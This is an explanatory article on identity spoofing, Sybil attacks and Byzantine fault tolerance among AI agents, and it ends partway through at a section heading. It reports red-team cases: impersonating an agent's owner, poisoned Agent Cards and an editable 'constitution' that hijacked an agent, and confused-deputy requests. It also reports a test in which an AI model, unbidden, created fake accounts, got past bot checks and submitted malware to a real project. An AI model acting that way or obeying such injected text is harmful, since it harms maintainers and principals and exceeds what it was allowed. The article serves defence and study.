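# Identity spoofing and Byzantine faults in heterogeneous networks of AI agents

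## Agents, identities and Byzantine faults: the background

Identity spoofing and Byzantine faults are two ways a single misbehaving AI agent can mislead the other agents in a network. An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that takes actions and exchanges messages to complete a task for a person or organisation, called its principal. Identity spoofing means getting others to accept a message or an agent as coming from someone other than its real source. A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a participant may behave in any way, including sending false messages or sending different messages to different peers.

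Computer scientists have worked on identity spoofing and Byzantine faults for decades in networks of ordinary computers. Both problems matter for AI because agents from different companies now deal with each other directly. Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) that businesses build their agents on different models, platforms and tools, and common protocols spare them from writing a custom connection for every pair. These agents often communicate in free-form language instead of through rigidly defined interfaces. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that the classical work on surviving faulty participants did not include such channels in its threat models.

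### Four agents and one invoice

Suppose four manufacturers buy steel together. Each has its own purchasing agent, and the four agents, A, B, C and D, run on different language models. The supplier sends an invoice for $48,000, of which each firm owes a quarter, and the agents must agree whether to pay or hold it. If all four pay, the steel ships. If all four hold, someone rings the supplier with questions. If some pay and others hold, the firms that paid have spent their money and have no steel.

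Agent D is rogue. An attacker may have taken it over, or its owner may want the others to pay the bill. A, B and C cannot tell which.

D can do harm by impersonating another agent. It sends A a forged vote to pay that appears to come from C, and A counts it as C's.

D can also use its own name and send different messages to different peers. Suppose each agent pays if at least three of the four votes, including its own, are for paying, and otherwise holds. A and B have checked the invoice and vote to pay. C votes to hold. D sends "pay" to A and "hold" to B and C. A counts three votes for paying and releases its $12,000, while B and C count only two and hold. All three honest agents have applied the rule correctly, but only A has paid. Stronger proof of D's identity would not have helped, because the other agents already knew who D was.

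A Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many separate participants, combines identity spoofing with Byzantine faults. *Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who registers thousands of invented agents with a coordinating server and swamps a vote. D would need far fewer. If D also registered as E, F, G and H, the three honest agents would be in the minority.

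### How agents find each other

An orchestrator is an agent that chooses other agents, gives them work and combines their results. The agents it directs are its subagents. Agent A might orchestrate the invoice check by giving the delivery notes to one subagent and the price list to another. Those subagents may belong to outside vendors, so A needs a way to find them and a common language for giving them work.

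The most prominent standard for this is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google launched in April 2025 and which reached its first stable version in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back it, and Huawei uses it to connect the assistant on its devices to the agents inside apps. Most of the same companies support a separate standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for connecting agents to tools and data.

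A2A assumes that the agent at the other end is opaque. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for builders (Ghumare, 2026), explains that a client sees none of that agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. The client instead gets an Agent Card, a file in which the agent states its name, its skills, the address where it takes requests and the kind of login it expects. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* lists three ways to find a card. The client can look at a fixed, "well-known" path on the provider's web domain, it can query a registry, which is a curated catalogue of cards, or a developer can write the card's details into the client's configuration. A2A does not define a standard registry, so a firm that wants one has to build it or use someone else's.

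Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, break the process into five steps:

1. A user gives the orchestrator a task, along with the addresses of one or more providers.
2. The orchestrator requests their Agent Cards.
3. It reads the cards and places their free-text fields, such as the description and the list of skills, in front of its language model.
4. The model decides whether to call on the agent in question.
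5. That agent does the work and returns a result, which the orchestrator passes on to the user.

No human has to look at the card at any stage. The Internet-Draft *AI Agent Discovery* (2026) also covers agents that search for help in the middle of a task rather than in advance.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 public Agent Cards. Their probe would miss any card in a private catalogue or behind a login, so the count is a poor guide to total A2A use. Still, 310 is very few for a protocol with this much backing, which suggests that most A2A traffic so far runs between parties who already know each other.

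### Signatures and challenges

The basic tool against forged messages is the public-key signature. Agent C generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. To sign the message "hold invoice 7731", C runs the message and its private key through a signing algorithm, which produces a string of characters called the signature. C sends the message and signature to A, which checks them using C's public key. The check fails if even one character of the message has been changed. As long as the algorithm is secure and C's private key stays secret, nobody else can produce a signature that passes, so D's made-up vote from C would fail the check.

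A provider can sign an Agent Card in the same way, after putting it into a canonical form. This is needed because two files can hold the same information with different field order or spacing, and a signature over one would not match the other. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the canonical form has the fields in a fixed order, no unnecessary spaces and no signature field. The client that receives the card puts it into the same form, fetches the public key and checks the signature. Signing is optional for the provider, since cards "MAY" carry a signature. Clients "SHOULD" verify at least one signature before they trust a card, which in technical standards means a strong recommendation but not a requirement.

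The Agentic AI Foundation's announcement lists signed cards as a means of "cryptographic identity verification", but a successful check proves less than that. Writing two weeks later on the foundation's own site, Ghumare more accurately says that a signature protects the card from tampering, and that the client must still decide whether to do business with the organisation behind the key. The signature block may include a link to the public key, so D can write a card under C's name, sign it with a new key and link to that key, and the signature will verify. A needs some independent reason to connect the key with firm C, such as a list of known keys that it already trusts. Even then, as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note, a correctly signed card from a legitimate publisher can contain deceptive claims about what the agent does.

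A signature also has no sense of time. If C once signed a bare "pay", with no invoice number, D can record that message and send it again next month. Challenge and response deals with this:

1. A makes up a long random number that it has never used before and sends it to the agent that claims to be C.
2. That agent signs the number with its private key and sends the signature back.
3. A checks the signature against C's public key.

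Replaying an old signature doesn't work, because nobody could have signed the number before A generated it. The private key never leaves C. Engineers call this exchange proof of possession. It lets A verify that the other side can use C's key at this moment, but not which software is using the key or what that software will do.

### Who is asking, and what it may do

Authentication means establishing that a message comes from C. Whether C may approve a $12,000 payment is a separate question of authorization, and firm C might well let its agent approve invoices only up to $10,000. Delegation means passing on a limited right to act for someone. Firm C's finance director delegates to agent C, which may in turn let a subagent read the delivery records, ideally without also letting it make payments.

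A2A covers these unevenly. The A2A specification treats agents "as standard enterprise applications" and leaves their identity to existing web security. The client obtains a credential (data that supports a claim about its identity or rights) outside the protocol and attaches it to every request. The server must check each request against the login requirements on its own card, but a card need not list any, which leaves little to check. Whoever builds the server decides what an authenticated client may do.

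Delegation can expose an agent's credentials to other agents. An A2A agent that reaches a step it has no right to take can pause the task and ask its client for authorization. If that client is working for another agent, it can pass the request up the chain. The specification recommends sending the resulting credential directly to the agent that needs it, because every agent along the way can read a credential sent inside the messages. This matters most for a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. If D is in the chain and copies C's token, it can act as C without breaking any cryptography.

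### Crashes, honest errors and Byzantine faults

An agent that crashes stops sending messages, and its peers eventually notice. An agent that makes an honest error follows the agreed procedure but gets the facts wrong. For example, its model might misread a decimal point, so it votes to hold a valid invoice and sends that same mistaken vote to all its peers. An agent with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way at all, including departing from the procedure and sending different votes to different peers.

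The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals surrounding an enemy city must agree on a common plan but can communicate only by messenger. Loyal generals follow the prescribed algorithm, while traitors "may do anything they wish". A Byzantine fault need not be malicious, however. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) names both malicious attacks and software errors as causes of arbitrary behaviour. If a bug makes D send mixed votes, that is also a Byzantine fault, even if D's owner did nothing wrong.

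Lamport and colleagues set two conditions for a solution. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Neither condition requires the order to be wise. They also say that a few traitors should not be able to bring about a bad plan, but they do not try to define "bad". A correct agreement protocol can therefore still lead four agents to agree to pay a fake invoice if the honest ones find it convincing.

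The paper's basic algorithm also assumes that the receiver of a message knows who sent it. The theory of tolerating lying agents therefore starts from a network with reliable identities, and an agent that can impersonate another violates that assumption.

D's mixed votes are an example of equivocation, which Clement, Junqueira and colleagues describe in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* as "making conflicting statements to different processes". Equivocation makes agreement harder to reach. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012) note in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement* that a network can tolerate a larger share of faulty members if those members have to send everyone the same message.

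The usual defence is a quorum, the number of matching votes that a protocol needs before anyone acts. Under a quorum rule for the invoice, an agent pays only on three votes to pay, holds only on three votes to hold, and otherwise waits. Any two groups of three out of four agents share at least two members. Only D is rogue, so at least one of those two is honest, and an honest agent votes only one way. One agent therefore cannot see three votes to pay while another sees three to hold. Castro and Liskov's protocol also requires three out of four when it has to survive one faulty server. According to a 2015 blog summary of *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, a server carries out a request once it holds 2f + 1 matching messages, including its own, where f is the number of faulty servers to survive.

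Under the new rule, A still counts three votes for paying, and pays. B and C see two votes each way, so they wait, possibly for ever. The rule provides safety, since honest participants never settle on conflicting decisions. It does not provide liveness, the guarantee that they eventually decide. Working protocols need further rounds of messages to provide both, and can do so only while the number of faulty participants stays below a limit.

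### Two meanings of "heterogeneous"

The word "heterogeneous" has two meanings in discussions of agent networks. One is that the agents run on different models and come from different builders, which should prevent one flaw from bringing them all down at once. Software engineers tried this long before language models, by having separate teams write the same program. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog review of Castro and Liskov's paper, describes the method as laborious and not always effective, because different developers tend to make similar mistakes. Whether different language models also make similar mistakes needs to be measured.

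It can also mean that the agents have different owners and answer to no common authority. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make a similar distinction between cooperative teams of agents and decentralised systems whose members may have competing objectives. Inside one company, an IT department issues every credential and can withdraw it within hours. The company's agents share a trust domain, the set of systems that accept the same authority for issuing identities. The four steel buyers do not share such a department.

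Either kind of variety can occur without the other. A single company may run four different models. Four rival firms may also all rent the same model, in which case a trick that fools one agent may well fool the rest. The invoice example has both kinds.

### Four views on the remedy

People who work on these problems disagree about what should stop agent D. One camp would extend the identity standards that companies already use for employees and software services, so that an ordinary IT department can issue and revoke an agent's credentials. Another thinks those standards depend too much on a shared authority and on software that stays in one place, and wants a new identity layer designed for agents. A third expects some properly identified agents to lie, and relies on agreement protocols that reach a sound result despite the lies. A fourth puts evidence above identity. They want A to check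 the delivery record against the purchase order before it pays for the steel, regardless of who is urging it to pay.

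## How a rogue agent passes itself off as another

Agent D can pass for agent C without breaking any cryptography by using a weaker sign of identity that A accepts, such as the name on a chat message, a card that anyone could have written, or a token that works for whoever holds it. D can also lie about whose orders it is carrying out, or invent new participants that agree with it, without impersonating C.

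### A copied display name

Chat platforms show each user under a display name, which the user can change. The platform also keeps a user ID that stays the same. An agent that identifies users only by display name will mistake anyone who copies a name for its original owner.

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tried this on live agents. They set up six, each on its own virtual machine with an email account, file storage and permission to run commands, and encouraged twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. People and agents talked over the chat platform Discord. The target in the eighth case study was Ash, an agent running on the language model Kimi K2.5, whose owner was called Chris. The attack went as follows:

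1. A researcher who was not the owner repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to Chris.
2. The researcher changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the user ID did not fit the new name, and refused again.
3. The researcher opened a new private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". Ash accepted the name and began preparing to shut down its own system.

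The false Chris then had Ash delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, character description and records of the people it had dealt with. The attacker also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrator access. OpenClaw, the open-source framework behind these agents, keeps an agent's operating instructions in text files that the agent can edit, so anyone Ash took for its owner could get it to rewrite its own rules.

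The researcher had the same Discord user ID in both channels. In the first channel, Ash could check the ID against the conversation so far, which tied it to a stranger. In the private channel, Ash started without that history or its earlier suspicions, so it judged by the display name and the tone of the conversation. A stable ID helps only if the agent has a trustworthy record of whose ID it is.

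Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's user ID into the agent's permanent instructions, next to the name. They add that this fix is specific to Discord, and that an agent working across many platforms may not have a stable ID. The case study involved one agent and gives no success rate. The impostor was a person, though another agent with a Discord account could have done the same.

### A forged or altered Agent Card

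Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* compares an Agent Card to a business card, since anyone can print one that says "doctor". A rogue program can likewise publish an Agent Card describing itself as the payment processor. A client that fetches the card may check that it has all the required fields and that the listed skills fit the task, but neither check shows who wrote the card.

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe two ways for an attacker to get a false card in front of a client. The easier way is to register a new web domain and publish the card there. The more serious way is to break into a real provider's domain and replace its card. A client that accepts cards only from approved domains will accept the replacement, because it comes from an approved domain. The client could still detect the swap by checking the card's signature, if the provider keeps its signing key somewhere else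 and the client already has the matching public key.

Either way, the attacker receives work meant for another agent. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) lists the risks as hijacked tasks, stolen data and impersonation. If D publishes a card in the name of the steel supplier's billing agent, A may send D the purchase order and ask whether $48,000 is the right amount, and D may falsely confirm it.

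*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu et al., 2026) measured how often language models choose forged agent cards. One model wrote a card for an invented agent and then ten near-copies, each with one small change, such as a letter swapped for a lookalike from another alphabet, a different web address or a higher version number. Another model saw the original among the copies and had to choose one card for a task. The attack succeeded if this second model chose a copy. Averaged over several models, the success rate was 82.0% in travel, 81.6% in healthcare and 82.8% in finance. On the Agent Network Protocol, a rival to A2A, the rate was 98%.

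These rates need a baseline. With one genuine card among eleven, a client that picked at random would be wrong about 91% of the time, so the models on A2A did only slightly better than chance. Li and colleagues also varied the number of forgeries and concluded that even modest increases make discovery fail almost every time. Most of that increase is what random choice would produce anyway:

| Forged cards beside the genuine one | Wrong choices observed | Wrong choices expected from guessing |
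|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

The test is also a poor measure of how many tasks an attacker would capture. Only one of the nine kinds of alteration the paper lists changes the address to which the client sends its request. A model that picked a copy with a new version number, for example, would count as deceived but would still contact the genuine agent.

The experiment shows that a language model cannot pick out the genuine card by reading, but the model was given little evidence of authenticity. The basic prompt told it to find a card with the right skills, which most of the copies had, and did not mention authenticity. A stricter prompt told it to look for a valid signature, but the template for the test cards had no signature field. Ordinary software is better suited to checking signatures anyway, because it can run the calculation and get a definite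 answer.

An attacker can also use the card to influence the model that reads it. In *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026), a demonstration by the network-testing equipment maker Keysight, a malicious agent puts instructions into its card, and the orchestrator's language model may take them for commands. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues cite an experiment by Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar (2026) in which poisoned cards redirected orchestrators to addresses the attacker controlled. The citing paper gives no success rate for the experiment, so the result is evidence that the attack can work, but not of how often it does.

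An agent can poison its card without using a false name, since a correctly signed card can still deceive. D can add a sentence to its own card telling A's model to prefer D for every task. The text doesn't have to look like a command. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues include exaggerated claims and invented accuracy figures among their ten kinds of card manipulation, and they found a real example in their survey of public cards.

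### A poisoned registry or name lookup

If A looks up firm C in a registry, it relies on the registry's operator to know which card is C's. A can check that the card came from the registry, but it usually cannot see how the operator decided that the card belonged to C.

The simplest attack is to register a name close to the real one. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes rogue cards that mimic legitimate agents through similar names, similar skills or typosquatting (registering a likely misspelling). The attack is even easier when an orchestrator searches by skill. If A asks for any agent that can check steel invoices, D only needs to list that skill.

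An attacker who can edit the registry can do more damage. If D changed the address in C's own entry, D would receive the requests of every client that looks up C, including those that spell the name correctly.

Suppose instead that A already knows C's web domain and needs no registry. A's computer still has to look up the domain's numerical address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. If D replaces that address with its own, A's request goes to D's machine. Ordinary web encryption (HTTPS) normally catches this, because the machine that answers must prove it holds a certificate for C's domain. The attack works if A's software skips that check, or if D has tricked a certificate issuer into giving it a certificate for C's domain.

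Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) write in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* that recent analyses document success rates of up to 70% for attacks on discovery. They take this figure from a survey by Kong and colleagues and do not mention how many agents were involved, which models they ran on or what counted as success. The results of A2ASecBench depend so heavily on the number of forged cards that, without such details, the 70% is not a reliable estimate of how often spoofing works.

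### A stolen or shared credential

If a rogue agent D obtains agent C's bearer token, it can act as C, with C's rights, until the token expires or someone revokes it. The server checks whether the token is valid and what it permits, but not who sent it, so its log will record D's actions as C's.

A rogue agent that steals another agent's token can impersonate it for as long as the token remains valid. Louck and colleagues, whose account of A2A draws on earlier literature and not on tests, say that the protocol does not enforce an expiry time and that some tokens remain valid for hours. In their example, an attacker intercepts a travel agent's token on public Wi-Fi and uses it days later to change flights. Developers have a reason to issue long-lived tokens because agents often pause a task and resume it later.

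A credential gives no protection if the server does not check it. Louck and colleagues tested the public server software for CORAL, a protocol in which a central server carries messages between the agents in a session. An agent that connects is supposed to present the session's ID, a secret key and its own agent ID. In every trial, the server accepted a wrong key as long as the session ID was valid. It also accepted an agent ID that was not on the session's member list. The server logged the mismatch but kept the connection open.

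The session ID had thus become a bearer token, so anyone who learned it could join under an invented name and listen. The server rejected every forged message that the researchers sent from outside an open connection, and it kept each session's data separate. The researchers left for later work the question of whether an impostor who had joined could then send messages that other agents would accept. They stress that the flaws were in this version of the software and not necessarily in the CORAL standard.

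Sharing credentials creates a similar problem without any theft. Suppose firm C gives the same token to its purchasing agent and to a small program that compiles monthly reports. A cannot tell which of the two sent a payment approval with that token. An attacker can therefore impersonate the purchasing agent by breaking into the reporting program, which may be less well protected. Copying a private key has the same effect, because every holder can produce valid signatures.

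### A false claim of authority

A rogue agent can be truthful about its own name and lie about whom it is acting for. Suppose a subagent that reads delivery records for firm C falsely tells A that C's finance director has approved the payment. A can verify that the subagent belongs to C, but it can't verify the approval without proof such as the director's signature on this invoice and this amount. If A pays without that proof, the subagent has authorized a payment it had no authority to approve.

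Impersonation is harder to spot when several agents stand between the person who gives an order and the agent that carries it out. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, that every exchange in a chain may be valid while the chain as a whole is unsafe. This can happen when an agent summarises a request, translates it or delegates part of it, and drops the information about where the request came from or what it was for. The next agent sees only a request from an agent it trusts. Agents that run on language models are especially prone to this because they tend to restate a task in their own words before passing it on.

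Li and colleagues tested an attack of this kind. An outside user asked a host agent to have a second agent fetch data from an address inside the second agent's private network. The user had no right to that data, but the host passed the request along, and the second agent, which did have access, fetched the data and sent it back. Engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its access rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The researchers planted a marker in the private data, and it reached the user in every trial in all three fields.

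They then put a commercial-grade filter, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, between the user and the host. The attack's success rate fell to 37% in travel, 23% in healthcare and 48% in finance. Requests for internal addresses have an obvious pattern that a filter can look for, so the filter may stop fewer false claims in plain English, such as "the finance director has approved this". But the system under attack, a host and three other agents all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, was adapted from A2A's official samples, and a company that had secured its agents properly should do better.

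No agent in this experiment used a false name. The second agent correctly believed that the request came from the host, and its mistake was to treat the host's identity as proof that the original request was legitimate.

### Invented extra identities

In a Sybil attack, D creates new participants instead of copying an existing one. The others check that each newcomer has a working account or a valid key, but not whether different accounts belong to different parties. Signatures alone do not help, since D can quickly generate a thousand key pairs. D gains extra votes, or the appearance that several independent parties agree with it.

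How hard it is to obtain an identity therefore matters a great deal. When Louck and colleagues tested whether an attacker could overload the CORAL server, one client opened twenty sessions and twenty connections in quick succession, and the server set no limit. A server that allows this is also poorly suited to counting votes. More generally, Yang and colleagues point out that a promise to tolerate a certain fraction of malicious agents is incomplete without a definition of who counts as a participant. Some systems let agents create more agents during a task, so the total can change during a vote.

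In July 2026, an AI agent invented identities of this kind without anyone telling it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could attack computer systems. It had deliberately given them internet access, and their developers' safeguards against cyber misuse were off. The Record reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 decided to attempt a supply-chain attack, slipping malicious code into software that other people use. It chose an open-source project whose maintainers were not involved in the test.

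The agent researched the public profiles of the project's developers. It created several GitHub accounts, using anonymising tools to get past the bot checks, and submitted a change that contained hidden malware. It then endorsed the change from other fake accounts, so that it seemed to have community support, and pressured the maintainer to accept it.

The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. According to Red Sky Alliance, a cybersecurity group, the maintainer had time to do so because GitHub doesn't run its automatic checks on a first-time contributor's code until a maintainer approves them. A valid new account can therefore be treated differently from an established one. The fake endorsements were meant to make up for the new account's lack of history.

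AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One attempt could include several of these actions, so dividing 19 by 122 does not give the chance that an agent will misbehave. Agents in ordinary use would also normally have their safeguards on.

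The fake accounts put pressure on a real maintainer, but it is unclear whether the agent meant to deceive real people. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI was not yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how much it believed it was in a fictional test.

The incident shows that a Sybil attack doesn't need a human attacker to set up accounts and write convincing messages for each. Mythos 5 did both while pursuing a goal that its testers had given it for another purpose. The operators of an open registry therefore have to expect Sybil attacks even from agents whose owners never intended any fraud.

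### A genuine agent under someone else's control

Suppose that A already has C's correct public key and requires a fresh signature on every message. This stops some of the attacks above and leaves others untouched:

| What D does | Does the signature check expose it? |
|---|---|
| Copies C's display name or card | Yes, because D cannot sign with C's key |
| Changes C's entry in a registry | Yes, if A got the key from somewhere else |
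| Steals C's bearer token | Yes, because the token alone is no longer enough |
| Steals C's private key | No |
| Invents an approval from C's finance director | Only if A also demands the director's signature |
| Registers extra agents under new names | No, because each can sign with its own key |
| Hijacks C itself | No |

A hijacked agent keeps its real name, account and key, but the attacker has changed what it does. Shapira and colleagues describe such a case in their tenth case study, again with Ash as the target. A researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file, but the text was hosted on an outside website where the researcher could still edit it.

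The researcher later added "holidays" to the constitution, days when Ash was to behave in particular ways. On one of these days, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce it. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link and explained what it was for, which could have spread the researcher's instructions further.

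Checking Discord user IDs would have stopped the false Chris, because his ID was not the owner's. The check would not have protected the agents that received messages from Ash, because those messages did come from Ash. Signatures would not have helped those agents either, since Ash's signatures would have been valid.

An agent's owner can also make it misbehave. Li and colleagues placed an agent with a valid card among honest ones and had it return fabricated results instead of doing the work it advertised. Although they instructed it to label its output as a security demonstration with made-up data, the rest of the system did not detect the fabrication in any of the three fields. The system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

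In the invoice vote, C can send A and B conflicting votes, each correctly signed, whether an attacker has hijacked it or its owner has told it to lie. If A and B later compare the votes they received, the signatures let them prove that C contradicted itself.

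## What is proved about conflicting messages, forged names and extra identities

D's contradictory votes do damage only if A, B and C act before comparing what they received. To compare, they must exchange more messages, and D can lie in those too. Computer scientists have proved how many honest agents are needed to overcome such lies. The number depends on whether the agents sign their messages, how late a message can arrive and whether each name belongs to a single agent.

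### Why three agents cannot survive one liar

Lamport and colleagues treat a vote as a series of broadcasts, in each of which one agent reports its vote to the others. Every broadcast must meet two conditions. The honest agents must all record the same vote, and if the sender is honest, they must record the vote it sent. Three agents cannot guarantee both conditions when one of them may lie and the messages are unsigned.

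Suppose C reports its vote to A and B, who then tell each other what they heard:

1. In one case, C is honest and sends "pay" to both. B is the liar and tells A that C sent "hold". A must record "pay", because an honest C sent it.
2. In another case, C is the liar. It sends "pay" to A and "hold" to B, and B truthfully tells A that C sent "hold".
3. A receives the same messages either way: "pay" from C, and a report of "hold" from B. It cannot tell the cases apart, so it must record "pay" in both.
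4. By the same reasoning, B must record "hold" whenever it hears "hold" from C, whatever A reports.
5. So when C is the liar, A records "pay" and B records "hold", although both are honest and followed the rules.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be "very suspicious" of informal arguments like this one, because equally plausible ones have turned out to be wrong. They cite their own rigorous 1980 proof, which rules out every protocol for three participants.

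Three agents cannot reach agreement if one of them may lie, and this implies a limit for larger groups. Suppose a protocol let six agents agree despite two liars. Three firms could then run two agents each. A dishonest firm would control only two agents, which the protocol tolerates, so the three firms would agree despite one liar. That is impossible, so the six-agent protocol cannot exist. In general, agreement despite f liars requires at least 3f + 1 agents, which means four for one liar, seven for two and ten for three. The same minimum applies when agreement only has to be approximate, as when generals need to attack within ten minutes of each other.

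### How four agents settle the invoice

With four agents, one extra round of messages is enough. In the invoice vote, D sent "pay" to A and "hold" to B and C. Under the algorithm of Lamport and colleagues, the agents don't count D's vote straight away:

1. D sends its vote to A, B and C.
2. A, B and C each tell the other two what they received from D.
3. Each of them takes the majority of the three values it now has. A missing message counts as "hold".

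| Agent | Received from D | Reported by the other two | Records D's vote as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pay | hold, hold | hold |
| B | hold | pay, hold | hold |
| C | hold | pay, hold | hold |

The agents do the same for the other three votes. When C sends "hold", D may falsely tell A that C sent "pay", but A has received "hold" from both C and B, so it goes with the majority and records "hold". A, B and C all finish with the same list: A pay, B pay, C hold, D hold. The rule requires three votes to pay, so all three hold and someone calls the supplier, whereas A paid alone when there was no extra round.

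D still has a vote, though. If it had sent "pay" to everyone, the count would have been three to one and all the honest firms would have paid. Lamport and colleagues accept this because a few liars can change the majority only when the honest participants are almost evenly split, in which case "neither decision could be called bad". They also acknowledge that agreement cannot correct a bad input. If one radar sends false data to every computer in a missile defence system, the computers will agree on false data, so the system needs several radars.

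The number of messages grows quickly. One vote among four agents takes nine messages, three from the sender and six reports, so the whole ballot takes 36. To tolerate two liars, the agents must run the same procedure on the reports, because a liar can send different reports to different agents. With seven agents, each vote then takes 156 messages and the ballot takes 1,092.

The protocol assumes that A knows who sent each message. It fails if D forges a single report from B and A counts it in place of the real one. A then has "pay" from D, "pay" apparently from B and "hold" from C. It records D's vote as "pay", counts three votes for paying and releases its $12,000 alone.

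In 1982, Lamport and colleagues suggested preventing such impersonation with fixed lines between the machines, since faulty nodes in a switching network could tamper with messages. Agents from different firms talk over the internet, which is a switching network, so they need another way to establish the sender. The paper's alternative is to sign every message.

### What signatures change

With signatures, three agents can reach agreement even if one of them lies. A liar can no longer misreport what an honest agent sent. In the three-agent example, B can't claim that an honest C sent "hold" without C's signature on that message. If C signs both "pay" and "hold", anyone with C's public key can use the two messages to prove that C lied, and A and B can both record the same default vote.

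Two or more dishonest agents can still cause trouble by choosing when to reveal a message. Suppose A and B are honest, while D and another agent, E, are dishonest and work together. D sends a signed "hold" to A and B and secretly gives E a signed "pay". If E shows the "pay" to A at the last moment, A learns of the conflict too late to warn B.

Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, solve this with a rule about signatures. Each agent that passes on a vote adds its own signature, and a vote that arrives in round k counts only if k different agents have signed it. To survive f liars, the agents run f + 1 rounds, which here means three:

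- If E shows A the "pay" in round 2, it carries two signatures, D's and E's, so A accepts it. A adds its own signature and sends it to B in round 3. A and B now both know that D sent conflicting votes, and they record the default.
- If E waits until round 3, the vote still has only two signatures, and A ignores it. A third signature would have to come from A or B, and an honest agent that signs a vote also sends it to everyone else.

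The method works no matter how many agents lie. It also needs far fewer messages than the older algorithms, because two different votes from one sender are enough to prove that the sender lied, so an agent never needs to pass on more than two.

Signatures don't lower the minimum number of rounds, however. In their 1983 journal article, Dolev and Strong prove that agreement requires at least f + 1 rounds whatever kind of messages the agents use. In the 1982 version, they note that this holds even if the faulty agents only fail to pass messages on.

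The theorem that signed broadcast survives any number of liars has two conditions, according to Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing. Every message must arrive within its round, and the agents need a public-key infrastructure, meaning a reliable way to know which public key belongs to whom. *On the Composition of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement*, by Lindell, Lysyanskaya and Rabin, also attributes this higher tolerance to adding such an infrastructure to the network. Agent A must therefore know which key is C's before the protocol starts.

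The guarantee is also limited to ensuring that the honest agents end up with the same list of votes, and rogue agents may have cast most of those votes. If three of the four steel buyers are rogue and all vote to pay, the honest buyer will have an accurate list that includes their three votes to pay.

Signatures also help when agents cannot all reach each other directly. With unsigned messages and only 3f + 1 agents, Lamport and colleagues' method needs a direct link between every pair. If messages are signed, honest agents only need to be able to reach each other through other honest agents. Neither version helps two subagents whose only link is a rogue orchestrator, because the orchestrator can drop their messages.

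### Why late messages bring the limit back

Signed broadcast depends on deadlines. An agent must know when a round is over and that no message from an honest agent is still on its way. If the deadline is too short, the agent will mistake slow agents for faulty ones.

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), studied partially synchronous networks. In these networks, either message delay has a maximum that nobody knows, or a known maximum holds only after some unknown moment, such as the end of an outage. Reaching agreement in them despite f liars takes at least 3f + 1 agents, with or without signatures.

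Three agents are enough to see why. A and C are honest, and D is the liar:

1. Suppose first that C has crashed, and A and D are honest and both want to pay. They cannot wait for C for ever, so after some time they pay.
2. Suppose instead that A has crashed, and C and D are honest and both want to hold. After some time they settle on holding.
3. Now suppose that nobody has crashed, A wants to pay and C wants to hold. D behaves towards A as in step 1 and towards C as in step 2, while messages between A and C are slow.
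4. A has no way to distinguish this from a crash of C, so it pays. C has no way to distinguish it from a crash of A, so it holds.

D signed all its messages with its own key. A and C could prove that D lied by comparing those messages, but A has already paid before they can compare them. Dwork and colleagues extend the argument to larger numbers of agents by replacing each agent with a group of up to f agents.

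Their results, combined with earlier ones, give the number of agents needed to survive f faults:

| Type of fault | Known maximum delay | No dependable deadline | No maximum delay at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Any number of faults | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Lies, with signatures | Any number of faults | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Lies, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

The last column covers deterministic protocols, which make no random choices. If delays can grow without limit, no such protocol can guarantee a decision, even if the only possible fault is a single crash.

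Agents on the open internet should plan for the middle column. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* points out that an attacker can slow down honest machines until the others treat them as faulty and exclude them, which is generally easier than taking them over. If a protocol relies on deadlines to prevent conflicting decisions, D can therefore easily cause such decisions by slowing down honest machines.

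### The arithmetic of quorums

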